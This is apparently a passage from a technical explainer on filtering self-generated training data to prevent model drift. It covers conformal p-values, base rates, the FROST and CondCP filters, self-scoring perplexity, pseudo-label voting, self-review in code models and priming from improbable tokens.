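If there are 199 calibration samples and 3 of them score at least as extreme as the candidate, p = 4/200 = 0.02. A filter that rejects every candidate with p ≤ 0.05 would reject this one.

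The formula works because a candidate from the same source as the calibration samples is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so it has a 4 in 200 chance of being among the four most extreme. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains that the probability of such a candidate getting a p-value of t or less is at most t, whatever score the filter uses.

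This cut-off limits how often the filter wrongly rejects samples that resemble the trusted corpus, but not how many drifted samples it accepts. Even if the score were a random number, the filter would reject no more than about 5% of good samples, but it would accept about 95% of drifted ones. A p-value of 0.02 does not mean that the candidate has a 2% chance of belonging to the corpus, because that chance depends on how common drifted samples are.

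The number of calibration samples limits how low the p-value cut-off can be. With 199 samples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, so a filter that rejects only at p ≤ 0.001 would never reject anything. That cut-off requires at least 999 calibration samples.

The guarantee is also an average over all possible calibration sets. With 199 samples and a cut-off of 0.05, about one calibration set in ten gives a true wrongful-rejection rate of 7% or more, which applies to every batch screened with that set. Bates and colleagues therefore construct more cautious p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, though these sometimes detect fewer outliers.

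Sharing one calibration set also makes the p-values depend on one another. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates how an unusual calibration set shifts them all in the same direction. This matters when testing whether a whole batch has drifted, because Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues calculated that when a batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, a Fisher test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate actually has a rate of 20.5%. They also show how to correct the test.

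### The same filter at different base rates

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 generated samples have drifted, and that a filter catches 80% of these while wrongly rejecting 5% of the other 900. It rejects 80 + 45 = 125 samples, so 36% of the rejected samples were good. It keeps 875, of which 20 have drifted. With the same two error rates, the results change greatly with the number of drifted samples:

| Drifted, out of 1,000 | Rejected | Good samples among the rejected | Kept | Drifted samples among the kept |
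|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65 | 49 (75%) | 935 | 4 (0.4%) |
| 100 | 125 | 45 (36%) | 875 | 20 (2.3%) |
| 500 | 425 | 25 (6%) | 575 | 100 (17%) |

The filter discards mostly good samples when drift is rare, and when drift is common it discards few good samples but leaves many bad ones in the training data.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can limit the share of rejected samples that are actually good. It sorts the p-values of m candidates, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most qk/m, where q is the highest acceptable share, and rejects the k candidates with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that, with conformal p-values, this keeps the share at or below q on average, even though the p-values depend on one another. Setting q to 10% would therefore avoid the 36% share in the example, but the procedure would generally reject fewer samples, so more drifted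 ones would pass.

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, give a general formula for a related case, in which a classifier tries to keep only real data from a mixture of real and model-generated samples. If a share α of the mixture is real, e₁ is the rate of wrongly rejecting real data and e₂ is the rate of wrongly keeping generated data, the real share after filtering is

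α(1 − e₁) / (α(1 − e₁) + (1 − α)e₂).

Substituting 0.9, 0.05 and 0.2 gives 0.977, matching the 855 good samples out of 875 in the example above. A classifier that kept each sample with probability 0.5 would halve the amount of data and leave the proportion of good samples unchanged.

Total variation distance limits these error rates, just as it limits a classifier's accuracy. Bakshi and Chakraborty note that e₁ + e₂ is at least 1 minus that distance. In the geometry example, where the distance was 0.3, a filter that wrongly rejected 5% of human solutions would let through at least 65% of the model's. Error rates of 5% and 20% are possible only if the distance is at least 0.75. If self-generated data has moved only slightly from the corpus, no cut-off can accurately separate the two one sample at a time.

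*Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) provides a real example of the base-rate problem, although its filter looks for near-copies of training images instead of drift. To find out what a similarity score meant, the researchers used pairs of real photographs, some of which showed the same lesion. Of the pairs with a similarity of at least 0.90, only 0.7%, or about one in 140, showed the same lesion. There were so many more pairs of different lesions that even the small fraction that scored at least 0.90 outnumbered all the true matches.

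### Limiting the poor samples that pass

A conformal method can also limit the number of poor samples kept, but it needs generated examples that a trusted judge has already assessed. In *Filtering with Confidence*, Wu and colleagues built such a filter for data augmentation, in which a model writes several new versions of each real example.

In one experiment, a language model extended each of 853 descriptions of medical symptoms with five new sentences, giving 4,265 synthetic samples. A cheap judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored all of them, and a more accurate one (Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored the 500 that came from 100 of the descriptions. Those 500 were the calibration data, which the method uses as follows:

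1. For each calibration description, find the lowest cut-off on the cheap score that would keep no more than ρ poor sentences according to the accurate judge.
2. Use these 100 values to choose a cut-off that should be high enough for a new description with a probability of, for example, 90%.
3. Apply it to the cheap scores of the remaining sentences.

Suppose a scorer that takes little compute gives the five sentences for one description scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the accurate judge finds only the one at 0.7 poor. If ρ is 0, the cut-off has to be just above 0.7, which also discards the good sentences at 0.6 and 0.4. The method limits how many poor sentences pass but not how many good ones are lost, which is the reverse of the p-value's guarantee.

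The full method, CondCP, gives each example its own cut-off, based mainly on calibration examples that resemble it. This makes the guarantee approximate, with an error the researchers can estimate. The guarantee is also relative to the accurate judge, which in this experiment was another language model and could be wrong.

Across three text classification tasks, the filter improved precision, recall and F1 (which combines the two) by up to 3 percentage points over training without synthetic data. Adding unfiltered synthetic sentences helped only with diagnosis.

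The researchers also tested CondCP on data with one rare class, using generated examples to make that class larger. They had no trusted judge for this, so they measured quality by closeness to real examples of the rare class, which makes it a distance score. The F1 scores, averaged over ten splits of the data, were:

| Training data | Thyroid disease | Card fraud | Handwritten 7s | Heart rupture |
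|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.139 | 0.732 | 0.894 | 0.033 |
| With all generated samples | 0.495 | 0.709 | 0.891 | 0.182 |
| With an ordinary quality cut-off | 0.507 | 0.711 | 0.892 | 0.182 |
| With CondCP | 0.542 | 0.807 | 0.896 | 0.211 |

The paper's headline gain of 40 F1 points is for thyroid disease, but adding generated samples without filtering accounted for 36 of them. The card fraud results are better evidence for the filter, because unfiltered samples made performance worse there and filtering them with CondCP produced a clear gain.

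A cut-off with a valid guarantee can still fail to improve the model. In a test with about 170 photographs of foxes and toucans, a single conformal cut-off for all images gave an accuracy of 76.3%, compared with 78.6% without any generated images and 82.3% with CondCP. These are averages of five runs that varied by several points, so the single cut-off may not have lowered accuracy, but there is no sign that it helped.

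On two of the text tasks, allowing one poor sample per original worked better than allowing none, probably because a limit of zero left too little new data. Stricter settings also tended to reduce the variety of the remaining data.

### When a stricter cut-off selects the wrong samples

A stricter cut-off gives the score, and any bias in it, more influence over which samples remain. Lautrup, Rajabinasab and colleagues (2025) saw this in *Disjoint Generation of Synthetic Data*, where they generated artificial tables, mostly of patient records. They split the columns into groups, trained a separate generator on each group, and joined the generated parts at random. They then scored each joined row with a validator, a classifier trained to distinguish real rows from rows whose parts had been shuffled, and kept only the rows that scored above a cut-off.

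The researchers raised the cut-off in steps for three validators: one with standard settings, one deliberately tuned poorly and one tuned carefully. For the first two, little changed until the cut-off was about halfway through the range where most scores lay. After that, most measures of the data's usefulness suddenly worsened and the privacy measures improved. The researchers interpret this as mode collapse, in which the accepted rows represent only a few kinds of record. Privacy can then appear better because the data no longer resembles most of the real patients.

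With the carefully tuned validator, correlations between columns became steadily more realistic and the other usefulness measures declined only slightly. Lautrup and colleagues add that most of the differences were small in absolute terms.

A simpler experiment replaced the generators' output with true values for each column, so any distortion had to come from the validator's choice of which rows to accept. Even with these good candidates, the validator with standard settings badly distorted the distribution of each variable and the relationships between variables. The tuned validator did much less damage.

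The same cut-off also accepted a different share of rows for each validator. To accept the top 10%, the cut-off had to be about 0.45 for the standard validator, 0.8 for the well-tuned one and 0.6 for the poorly tuned one.

### FROST: a cut-off that moves during training

*Let Training Guide Selection*, by Wu and colleagues, describes FROST, a filter that checks whole batches before single samples. FROST sets its cut-offs during training and relies on gradients. A sample's gradient is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, that shows how changing each parameter would affect the model's error on that sample. Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient to reduce this error.

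FROST scores a synthetic sample by multiplying its gradient by the average gradient of recent real data, parameter by parameter, and adding up the results. If the average real gradient is (2, 1), a synthetic sample with gradient (1, 1) scores 2 + 1 = 3. For a small training step, a positive score means learning from the sample should reduce the error on real data. A sample with gradient (−1, 1) scores −2 + 1 = −1, so learning from it should make the model slightly worse on real data. To save computation, FROST uses only the parameters of one layer near the model's output.

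The filter then works in two stages:

1. **The batch band.** FROST averages the scores in each synthetic batch and compares this average with those of recent batches (up to 200 for images and 50 for text). If it lies between 0.025 standard deviations below their mean and 1 above it, the whole batch is used for training.
2. **The quartile rule.** In any other batch, FROST looks at individual samples. It removes the lowest-scoring quarter, along with any sample whose score is more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the third quartile. If the middle half of the scores runs from 0 to 4, it keeps samples from 0 to 10.

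For the first 5% or so of training, the model learns only from real data while FROST collects the scores it needs for comparison.

The upper limits are there because the score measures a sample's usefulness accurately only for small steps. A sample with a very large gradient can have a high score and still cause an update that overshoots. In one test, researchers continued training a partly trained image classifier on batches from different score ranges. Batches from above the band produced a higher early peak in accuracy but did worse on average, and after 30 steps the model was at 57.2%, against 59.9% with batches from inside the band. The test used a single starting point and three repeats, so it is at best weak evidence about a full training run.

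On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the researchers added synthetic images from three generators to the real training data. Each selection method removed the same share of synthetic images, about a quarter. Accuracy on real test images, in percent, was:

| Synthetic images used | FLUX.1 | SANA | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.04 | 76.04 | 76.04 |
| All | 80.31 | 79.32 | 79.46 |
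| Random selection | 80.33 | 79.61 | 79.34 |
| Selection from groups nearest to real images (DS3) | 80.01 | 79.77 | 79.44 |
| FROST | 80.89 | 79.97 | 80.60 |

FROST gained between 0.58 and 1.14 points over using all the images. DS3, which selects images by closeness in a feature space, did no better on average than removing images at random. This is evidence that the samples nearest the corpus aren't necessarily the best ones to train on.

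The text-to-SQL test, in which a small language model learned to turn questions into database queries, gave a similar result. The model answered 57.1% of questions correctly after training on real data alone, 64.8% with all the synthetic data and 65.7% with FROST, which removed 20.4% of the synthetic data. Removing the same amount at random gave 64.1%. Compared with using all the synthetic data, FROST raised accuracy by 3.6 points on the hardest questions but lowered it by 2.3 points on the next hardest.

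How much FROST removes may depend more on its rules than on the quality of the data. The quartile rule removes the lowest quarter of a batch even if every sample in it is good. A variant of the text-to-SQL test that discarded every batch outside the band removed 80% of the synthetic data. A quarter of that is 20%, almost exactly what the full method removed.

The best evidence that FROST can prevent harm comes from an advertising system at Meta, where the synthetic examples had uncertain labels. Compared with using real data alone, adding all the synthetic examples increased the prediction error by 0.211%, adding a random 30% of them increased it by 0.023%, and using FROST reduced it by 0.096%. But the researchers changed both the band and the quartile rule for this system, so this result does not show that the standard settings work everywhere.

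### Fixed, quantile and moving cut-offs

A fixed cut-off is a number chosen in advance. *S3OD* (2025) describes a generated dataset for training models to outline the main object in a picture. One of its filters has a separate model outline the object in the picture and in its mirror image, and rejects the sample if the two outlines overlap by less than 0.8. Limits on importance ratios in reinforcement learning are usually fixed too, and so is the proposed danger level of 10⁻³ for the probability of a text's keyword.

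Fixed cut-offs are easy to reproduce and cannot drift with the data. Using one means assuming that a score means the same thing for every model, task and stage of training. That is reasonable for the overlap of two outlines, but much less so for validator scores or perplexity. A fixed cut-off would work especially badly for FROST's scores, because gradients usually shrink as a model learns.

A cut-off set at a quantile of held-out corpus scores adjusts to the scale of the score, and anyone who changes the model can recalculate it. It assumes that the held-out samples represent all the good data the filter will encounter. If they are all short algebraic solutions, the filter may reject far more than 5% of good geometric proofs, because the 5% rate is guaranteed only for data from the same source as the held-out samples. Lautrup and colleagues instead take the top 10% of the candidates. This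 assumes that the share of acceptable candidates is known, and the rule accepts 10% of a batch even when the entire batch is bad.

Using a moving cut-off means assuming that recent data was mostly acceptable. Lautrup and colleagues usually lowered their cut-off slightly whenever a round accepted no rows. This made little difference to their results, but in principle, lowering a cut-off until some rows pass will eventually let in bad data.

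FROST is safer in one respect, because it always computes its scores from real data, but its cut-offs depend only on how synthetic samples compare with one another. Suppose the average batch score falls by one standard deviation over 2,000 batches. A new batch would then typically score only about 0.05 standard deviations below the mean of the previous 200. If batch scores follow a normal distribution, the share of batches inside the band would fall only from 35% to 34%, and the quartile rule would still remove about a quarter of the rest. The average score could eventually become negative, meaning that typical synthetic samples were making the model worse on real data, with almost no change in how much FROST removed. Adding a fixed cut-off at zero for the batch average would prevent this.

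## Can a model tell when its own output has drifted?

A moving cut-off like FROST's can follow a slow decline and fail to flag it. The problem is worse when a model scores its own output, because the probability it assigns to a sample is also the chance that it will produce that sample. The model's typical output will therefore score as ordinary whether or not it resembles the trusted corpus.

This follows from a simple identity. Call a sample's negative log-probability its surprise. For samples from a model p, the average surprise under a reference model q is

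entropy of p + KL divergence of p from q.

The KL divergence is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise, so no other reference model can give p's output a lower average surprise than p does.

### How a self-scoring filter narrows the data

Suppose that a trusted corpus contains three kinds of solution in the proportions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and that a model has learned these proportions exactly. A filter accepts each solution with a probability equal to the model's own probability for it. The accepted solutions are then in the proportions 0.49 to 0.04 to 0.01, because each probability has been multiplied by itself. Dividing by their total, 0.54, gives about (0.91, 0.07, 0.02). If the model learns this distribution and the filter runs again with the new probabilities, the result is sharper still:

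| Round | Distribution | Average surprise under the original model | Average surprise under the current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.0004 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The surprise is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The data looks better by this measure every round, even though the rarest kind of solution has fallen from one in ten to about one in 2,400. A filter that rejects only high perplexity would pass every sample if its cut-off were loose enough to accept all three kinds of solution in the corpus.

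A two-sided cut-off doesn't help if the reference model is updated along with the model being trained. In round 1, the average surprise and the current model's entropy are both 0.35, so the cut-off would not detect any drift.

### Frozen reference models and two-sided cut-offs

With the original model frozen as the reference, the expected average surprise is still 0.80, so the 0.49 in round 1 is clearly too low. The surprise of a single corpus sample has a standard deviation of about 0.70, so the average over a batch of 100 has a standard error of about 0.07, and the gap of 0.31 is more than four times that.

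This is the typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues. It again needs a batch of samples, because a filter judging samples one at a time would reject the most common solution as too predictable, and that solution makes up 70% of the corpus. A long document is easier to test than a short answer because its score already averages over many tokens.

Even on a large batch, a test of average surprise can miss the complete loss of one kind of solution. For example, the distribution (0.77, 0, 0.23) has none of the second kind, but its average surprise under the original model is 0.80, the same as the corpus. Detecting this loss requires comparing the proportions or using a coverage measure like the one Alaa and colleagues proposed.

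Drift in real language models can either lower or raise the perplexity of their output. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2 on a mixture of human text and text from its previous version. They measured the generated text's perplexity under a frozen model trained only on the human text. When they sampled each token from the 50 most likely candidates, perplexity fell over the generations and its distribution narrowed. When sampling was unrestricted, perplexity rose, its distribution widened, and the text became increasingly incoherent. An upper cut-off on perplexity could have caught only the drift under unrestricted sampling.

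A frozen reference has its own drawback, since a model that has learned a valid new method of proof will also appear to have drifted.

Using a second model as the judge avoids the identity above, but two models trained on similar data can make the same errors. A second model that has learned something different helps more. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026), for example, replaces the generator's confidence with a separate classifier trained to tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning.

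### Detectors of machine-written text

Drayson and colleagues also tested whether a detector of machine-written text could prevent the decline when nobody knows which training samples humans wrote. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small text classifier, on human text and the output of 27 language models. Its AUROC was 0.986 on similar text and 0.943 on a harder test with unfamiliar subjects and text from GPT-4, which was not among the 27.

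They used the detector to decide how often each sample should appear in the training data, instead of rejecting samples at a cut-off. A sample's weight is (1 − q)^b, where q is the estimated probability that a machine wrote it and b is at least 1. With b = 1, a sample with q = 0.2 is eight times as likely to be drawn as one with q = 0.9, and with b = 2 it is 64 times as likely. They drew samples with replacement until the new training set was 50% larger than the original pool, with at most ten copies of any sample.

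The experiment ran for ten generations on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, a more recent small model, with two sampling methods and three mixtures of human and generated text. In all 12 settings, the final model had lower perplexity on human test text than one trained on the whole pool. With equal amounts of human and generated text, the reduction ranged from 1.5% to 4.5% in three of the four settings and was 25.7% in the fourth, GPT-2 with unrestricted sampling. In three of the SmolLM2 settings, however, the generated text's measured similarity to human text was lower than without the detector.

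With equal amounts of human and synthetic text, the method did better than training on the human text alone. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic samples are valuable. But the resampled set was also about three times the size of the human set, counting repeats, so extra training may explain part of the gain. The experiments covered fine-tuning two small models, with 117 million and 360 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles, not training from scratch.

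Without resampling, the generated text became easier to detect as it drifted. This gives the detector a clear advantage over a model's own score, which becomes more favourable with drift. But the detector estimates whether a human or a model wrote a text, not how good it is, so it helps mainly when the pool still contains human text to protect.

### Testing a whole corpus

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, proposed a test for a corpus of unknown origin. The test measures vocabulary variety, how quickly the frequency of word sequences falls from common sequences to rare ones, and how much three small language models disagree about each document's perplexity. Earlier work on detectors had found that such models disagree less about generated text than about human text. The overall score is the Mahalanobis distance of these three measurements from those of clean reference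 text.

To test it on unfamiliar generators, they removed from the panel any model of the same family as the generator. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.96 across four generators. Each test used only 12 clean and 12 generated documents, and results varied by 0.05 to 0.15 between two random seeds, so the differences between generators mean little.

A cut-off set from the same 15 documents used to fit the score wrongly flagged 21% of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical samples, against a target of 5%. Setting it from 100 separate documents brought the rate to between 4% and 7% in every domain. But most of the "clean human" text in this experiment came from templates, so the rates could be different on real contracts or medical notes.

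Other results were less encouraging:

- **Combining the measurements did not help.** Vocabulary variety alone had a rank correlation of 0.969 with the share of synthetic text, compared with 0.930 for the full score. The synthetic text was crude and repetitive, which favoured the vocabulary measure.
- **Removing text only did harm.** Myakala and colleagues mixed eight invented facts into a corpus that was 70% synthetic, and then removed the highest-scoring pieces before fine-tuning. The model learned nearly all the facts without any filtering. When they removed 75% of the pieces, recall fell from 100% to 75% with one kind of synthetic text and from 87.5% to 62.5% with the other, because the filter had started to delete the facts.
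- **They did not test repeated self-training.** All the synthetic text was either written by hand or generated in a single pass. They also had not yet compared the score with existing detectors.

### Confident wrong labels

When a model labels its own training questions, a common filter uses agreement among the model's answers as a measure of confidence. The model answers each question several times, the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, and the filter counts how many answers match it.

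Majority voting works if the errors are scattered, but not if the model tends to make the same mistake. Suppose it gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. The wrong answer wins a majority vote over 11 samples about 75% of the time and over 101 samples about 98% of the time, so adding votes makes the wrong label look more certain.

*Tempo-Zero* (2026) compares majority votes among a model's own answers to questions about videos with answers computed by running a program. The vote failed to give the right label for 56.8% of questions with a 4-billion-parameter model and 48.2% with an 8-billion-parameter one. With the smaller model, all eight answers agreed on a wrong label for 21.3% of questions, so even a filter that required unanimity would have kept those labels.

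Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, measured how label accuracy changes over repeated training. They made two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. Each round works as follows:

1. The Challenger trains to write questions on which about half of the Solver's answers agree.
2. It writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times.
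3. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. The filter keeps questions for which between three and seven of the ten answers match it.
4. The Solver trains on these questions, with a reward for matching the label.

The filter sets both an upper and a lower limit on agreement because the Solver learns little from questions with near-unanimous answers, while very low agreement suggests an unclear question or an unreliable label. *RISE* (2026) uses a similar range for models that handle images. However, the upper limit discards many of the labels most likely to be right.

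Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the pseudo-labels for 200 questions per round, and assumed it was always correct. Pseudo-label accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and then to 63% over three rounds. In a separate check with Gemini as the judge, it fell from 71% to 49% over the same rounds and to 42% in the fourth. The exact accuracy is therefore uncertain, but the decline was large with both judges.

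The questions became harder, so the decline does not mean that the Solver became worse at mathematics. The first-round Solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's. The third-round Solver did slightly better on the third round's questions, at 50.5%. A 4-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% before training to about 49% after three rounds, then dropped to 46.5% in the fourth.

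Label errors do not fully explain that drop. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were correct, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when 49% were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that a loss of diversity or amplified model biases may also be responsible.

When one model filled both roles, its labels were 63% accurate in the first round and 33% in the third, compared with 71% and 49% for the two-model version. The single model's benchmark score peaked after one round. Separating the roles evidently helped, even though both models started as the same model, but the labels still became less accurate.

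*Learning What to Practice* (2026) found a similar decline when measuring pseudo-labels against human-verified answers. Pseudo-label accuracy fell from 83% to 65% over five rounds, despite a confidence filter. Using a memory of past errors to guide training raised accuracy to 72% on the fifth round's questions.

### Self-review in code models

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) compare self-review with fixed rules more directly in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*. They trained four code models for five rounds on the models' own programs, with 5,000 programs per round. The fixed filters accepted programs that compiled, or those that were long enough and not too repetitive. The self-review filters had the model score 20,000 of its own programs and kept the best quarter, based either on lowest perplexity or on how much more probability the model gave to "good" than to "bad" when assessing each program.

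The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two tests, HumanEval+ and then MBPP+. For each type of filter, it shows the filter with the best final HumanEval+ score.

| Model | Before | No filter | Fixed filter | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
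| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

Every model became much worse, whichever filter was used. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training requires outside verification, but their results do not establish this. Self-review gave the best HumanEval+ score for three of the four models, and using no filter gave the best MBPP+ score for two.

The fixed filters were also weak verifiers. The compile filter, for example, would accept a function called "add" that subtracts. On Qwen2.5-Coder, self-review led to a better HumanEval+ score than the compile filter, even though the compile filter raised the share of accepted programs that passed a basic execution check from 33% to 90% and self-review left it at 32%.

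Small differences between the filters mean little. With the compile filter, Qwen2.5-Coder's final score on HumanEval, an easier version of HumanEval+, was 23% of its starting value. Reversing 5% of the filter's decisions at random lowered this to 4%, but reversing 20% gave 26%. If filter errors caused the drop, reversing 20% should have lowered the score at least as much as reversing 5%, so chance probably has a large influence on the final scores.

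Song and colleagues also prove that self-review has no effect once the model gives all its likely outputs the same acceptance probability, because the filter then keeps programs at random and leaves their proportions unchanged. They say that the good-or-bad filter approached this state, with its scores rising as correctness fell. Their round-by-round tables don't show this rise because they list only the share of programs kept, which the method fixes at 25%. The perplexity filter, by contrast, can do harm even if its scores never become constant, since always keeping the most probable quarter narrows the data, as in the sharpening example.

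They also give a condition under which a model can replace an outside reviewer. If the model's acceptance probability never differs from the reviewer's by more than ε, and the reviewer accepts at least a share z of the generated programs, then the total variation distance between the two distributions of accepted programs is at most ε / (z − ε). If ε is 0.05 and z is 0.55, the limit is 0.1. If z falls to 0.1, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. A small error in judgement can therefore matter much more when good programs are rare.

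### When self-judgement can work

The best argument for self-judgement is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. A model may have difficulty factoring 8,633 but easily confirm the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. Such a check uses information that the answer's probability does not contain.

A check does not have to be very accurate to help. If 40% of a model's answers are correct, and it accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, then 64% of the accepted answers are correct. Suppose the model then learns the distribution of accepted answers. If the check makes new, independent errors in the next round, the correct share of accepted answers rises to 83%. If it always accepts the same mistakes, the model now produces only answers that pass, and the share stays at 64%. The filter is then constant, as in Song and colleagues' theorem, but it has already raised the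 correct share from 40% to 64%.

Several experiments show gains of this kind. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that pseudo-label accuracy rose over three rounds. It started with some human-labelled examples and took its other questions from an existing dataset, so unlike in R-Zero, no Challenger was making the questions harder. *RemoteZero* (2026), which trains a model, without labels, to reason about geographic images, reports that test accuracy rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth. The gains were levelling off by then, but continued when the researchers added more data.

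The benefit of self-review may also depend on how much checking a model has already done. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude and Codex, two AI coding systems, each review its own draft programs, with opposite outcomes. The paper attributes this to Claude having already checked more of its work while writing, so a review had little to add, whereas Codex still had errors it could find. The experiment tested how well the models corrected individual programs, not how well they selected training data.

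The evidence supports using self-judgement to choose among a model's answers for a few rounds, particularly when the check involves more than repeating the answer. It does not support using self-judgement to decide when to stop. In every round, R-Zero's filter required three to seven answers out of ten to agree, but the labels that passed became much less accurate. This decline could be detected only by using answers from outside the loop.

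## What does learning from an improbable sample do to a model?

Rejecting samples to which a model assigns low probability makes sense only if learning from them does more damage than learning from probable ones. The training rule gives some reason to expect this, but less than one might infer from the loss figures.

### One training step

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. If the model gives probability p to the token in the training text, the loss is −ln p. The gradient of this loss is p − 1 for that token's logit and, for every other token's logit, that other token's probability. Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient, so the logit of the token in the text rises and all the others fall.

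A token with probability 0.001 has a loss of 6.91, ten times the loss of 0.69 for a token with probability 0.5. But the gradient on the token's logit is only about twice as large, at −0.999 compared with −0.5, and its magnitude can't exceed 1 for any token.

The difference grows over repeated steps. If there are only two possible tokens and each step changes the logits by the gradient, raising a token's probability to 0.9 takes five steps from 0.5 and eight from 0.001. The gap between the two logits changes by 2.4 from a start of 0.5 and by 9.1 from a start of 0.001, because the gradient for the improbable token stays near its maximum until the token becomes fairly likely.

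Training on one text can affect another because it changes parameters that the model uses for both. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) expresses the effect of one small training step on another text as the product of the learning rate and three factors. Two are gradients with respect to logits, which are bounded. The third, which is not bounded in this way, measures how far the two texts' logits depend on the same parameters. The paper concludes that this overlap is the main cause of interference. A token's probability does not determine the overlap, so only experiments can show whether improbable samples do more damage.

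### Priming by a single new fact

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) inserted one new text at a time into a model's training and looked for effects on unrelated answers. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to help create 1,320 short texts, each leading up to one of 12 keywords (three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods). The texts ranged from true facts to randomly shuffled words. One text, an invented story about hurricanes, made vermilion the colour of joy.

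For each text, the researchers replaced one of the eight samples in every training batch with that text, for 20 to 40 batches in a row. They then gave the model prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of sand is". The priming score is the average over these prompts of

P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt).

If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 after one prompt and from 0.001 to 0.002 after another, the ratios are 100 and 2, and the score is their average, 51. A score of 1 means no change on average. The keyword can still be improbable when the score is high, so the researchers also sampled text from the model and confirmed that the keyword appeared more often. After learning the hurricane text, for example, one model wrote that polluted water is often muddy brown but can also be vermilion.

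Of eight measurements taken before training, the keyword's probability in its context correlated most consistently with priming. The others included the text's length, its readability and the model's total loss on it. When the keyword's probability was below about 10⁻³, the keyword leaked into other answers, and above that threshold there was very little priming. The pattern held for all 12 keywords and for models from the PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama families.

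The link between a text's improbability and priming was already clear after the model had trained on the text three times, even when those times were 20 batches apart. Priming was much weaker on prompts about a different theme. The link was also much weaker when the text was in the model's prompt instead of its training data.

One natural explanation is that memorising a surprising text requires a larger change to the model, as in the two-token example, and that this larger change also affects its output in unrelated contexts. Priming increased along with memorisation during the first five steps in PaLM-2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues say the mechanism is still unknown.

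### Two ways to reduce priming

The "stepping-stone" method rewrites a text so that a related idea comes before the surprising keyword. For example, where one text claimed that a ripe banana is vermilion, the rewrite first described the banana as bright red-orange, which made "vermilion" easier to predict. This could help because it spreads the improbability over two words. If the keyword originally had probability 0.0001, the rewrite might have an intermediate word with probability 0.01, followed by the keyword with probability 0.01. The combined probability is the same, but neither word falls below 0.001.

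Sun and colleagues applied this to the four texts that had caused the most priming for each keyword. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by 50% in the Gemma and Llama models, and the models still memorised the original claims. Ordinary rewriting and adding the claim's logical consequences both reduced priming less.

The researchers see this as strong evidence that low keyword probability causes priming. But the new banana text also mentions that bananas are typically yellow, so it changes more than the keyword's probability. Texts chosen because they did worst also tend to improve somewhat on a second test by chance, although the comparison with ordinary rewriting partly controls for that.

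The other method, "ignore-top-k", leaves the text unchanged. After training, it cancels the largest 8% of parameter changes and keeps the rest. In PaLM-2, this reduced the median priming score by 96%, while leaving memorisation largely intact and the model's ability to predict Wikipedia text no worse. Cancelling only the largest 4% had a mild effect. The researchers discovered the method by accident, after finding that the largest 15% of changes alone preserved both the memorised fact and the priming.

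Neither method necessarily eliminates the problem. If the priming score is 100, a 96% reduction still leaves the keyword, on average, four times as likely as before.

### How far the 10⁻³ cut-off generalises

The cut-off applies to one important word, not to a whole text. One improbable keyword barely raises the perplexity of a longer text, so a perplexity filter could easily accept a text that causes priming. Sun and colleagues knew which word to check because they had chosen the keywords. A filter for ordinary training data would have to identify the important words or check every token.

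Checking every token would flag much good human writing. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) measured token probabilities in the human-written solutions of MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. Under the small model Gemma 2 2B, about 6% of the tokens had a perplexity (1/p for a single token) above 1,000, which puts their probability below the 10⁻³ cut-off. At that rate, a 50-token solution would contain about three such tokens.

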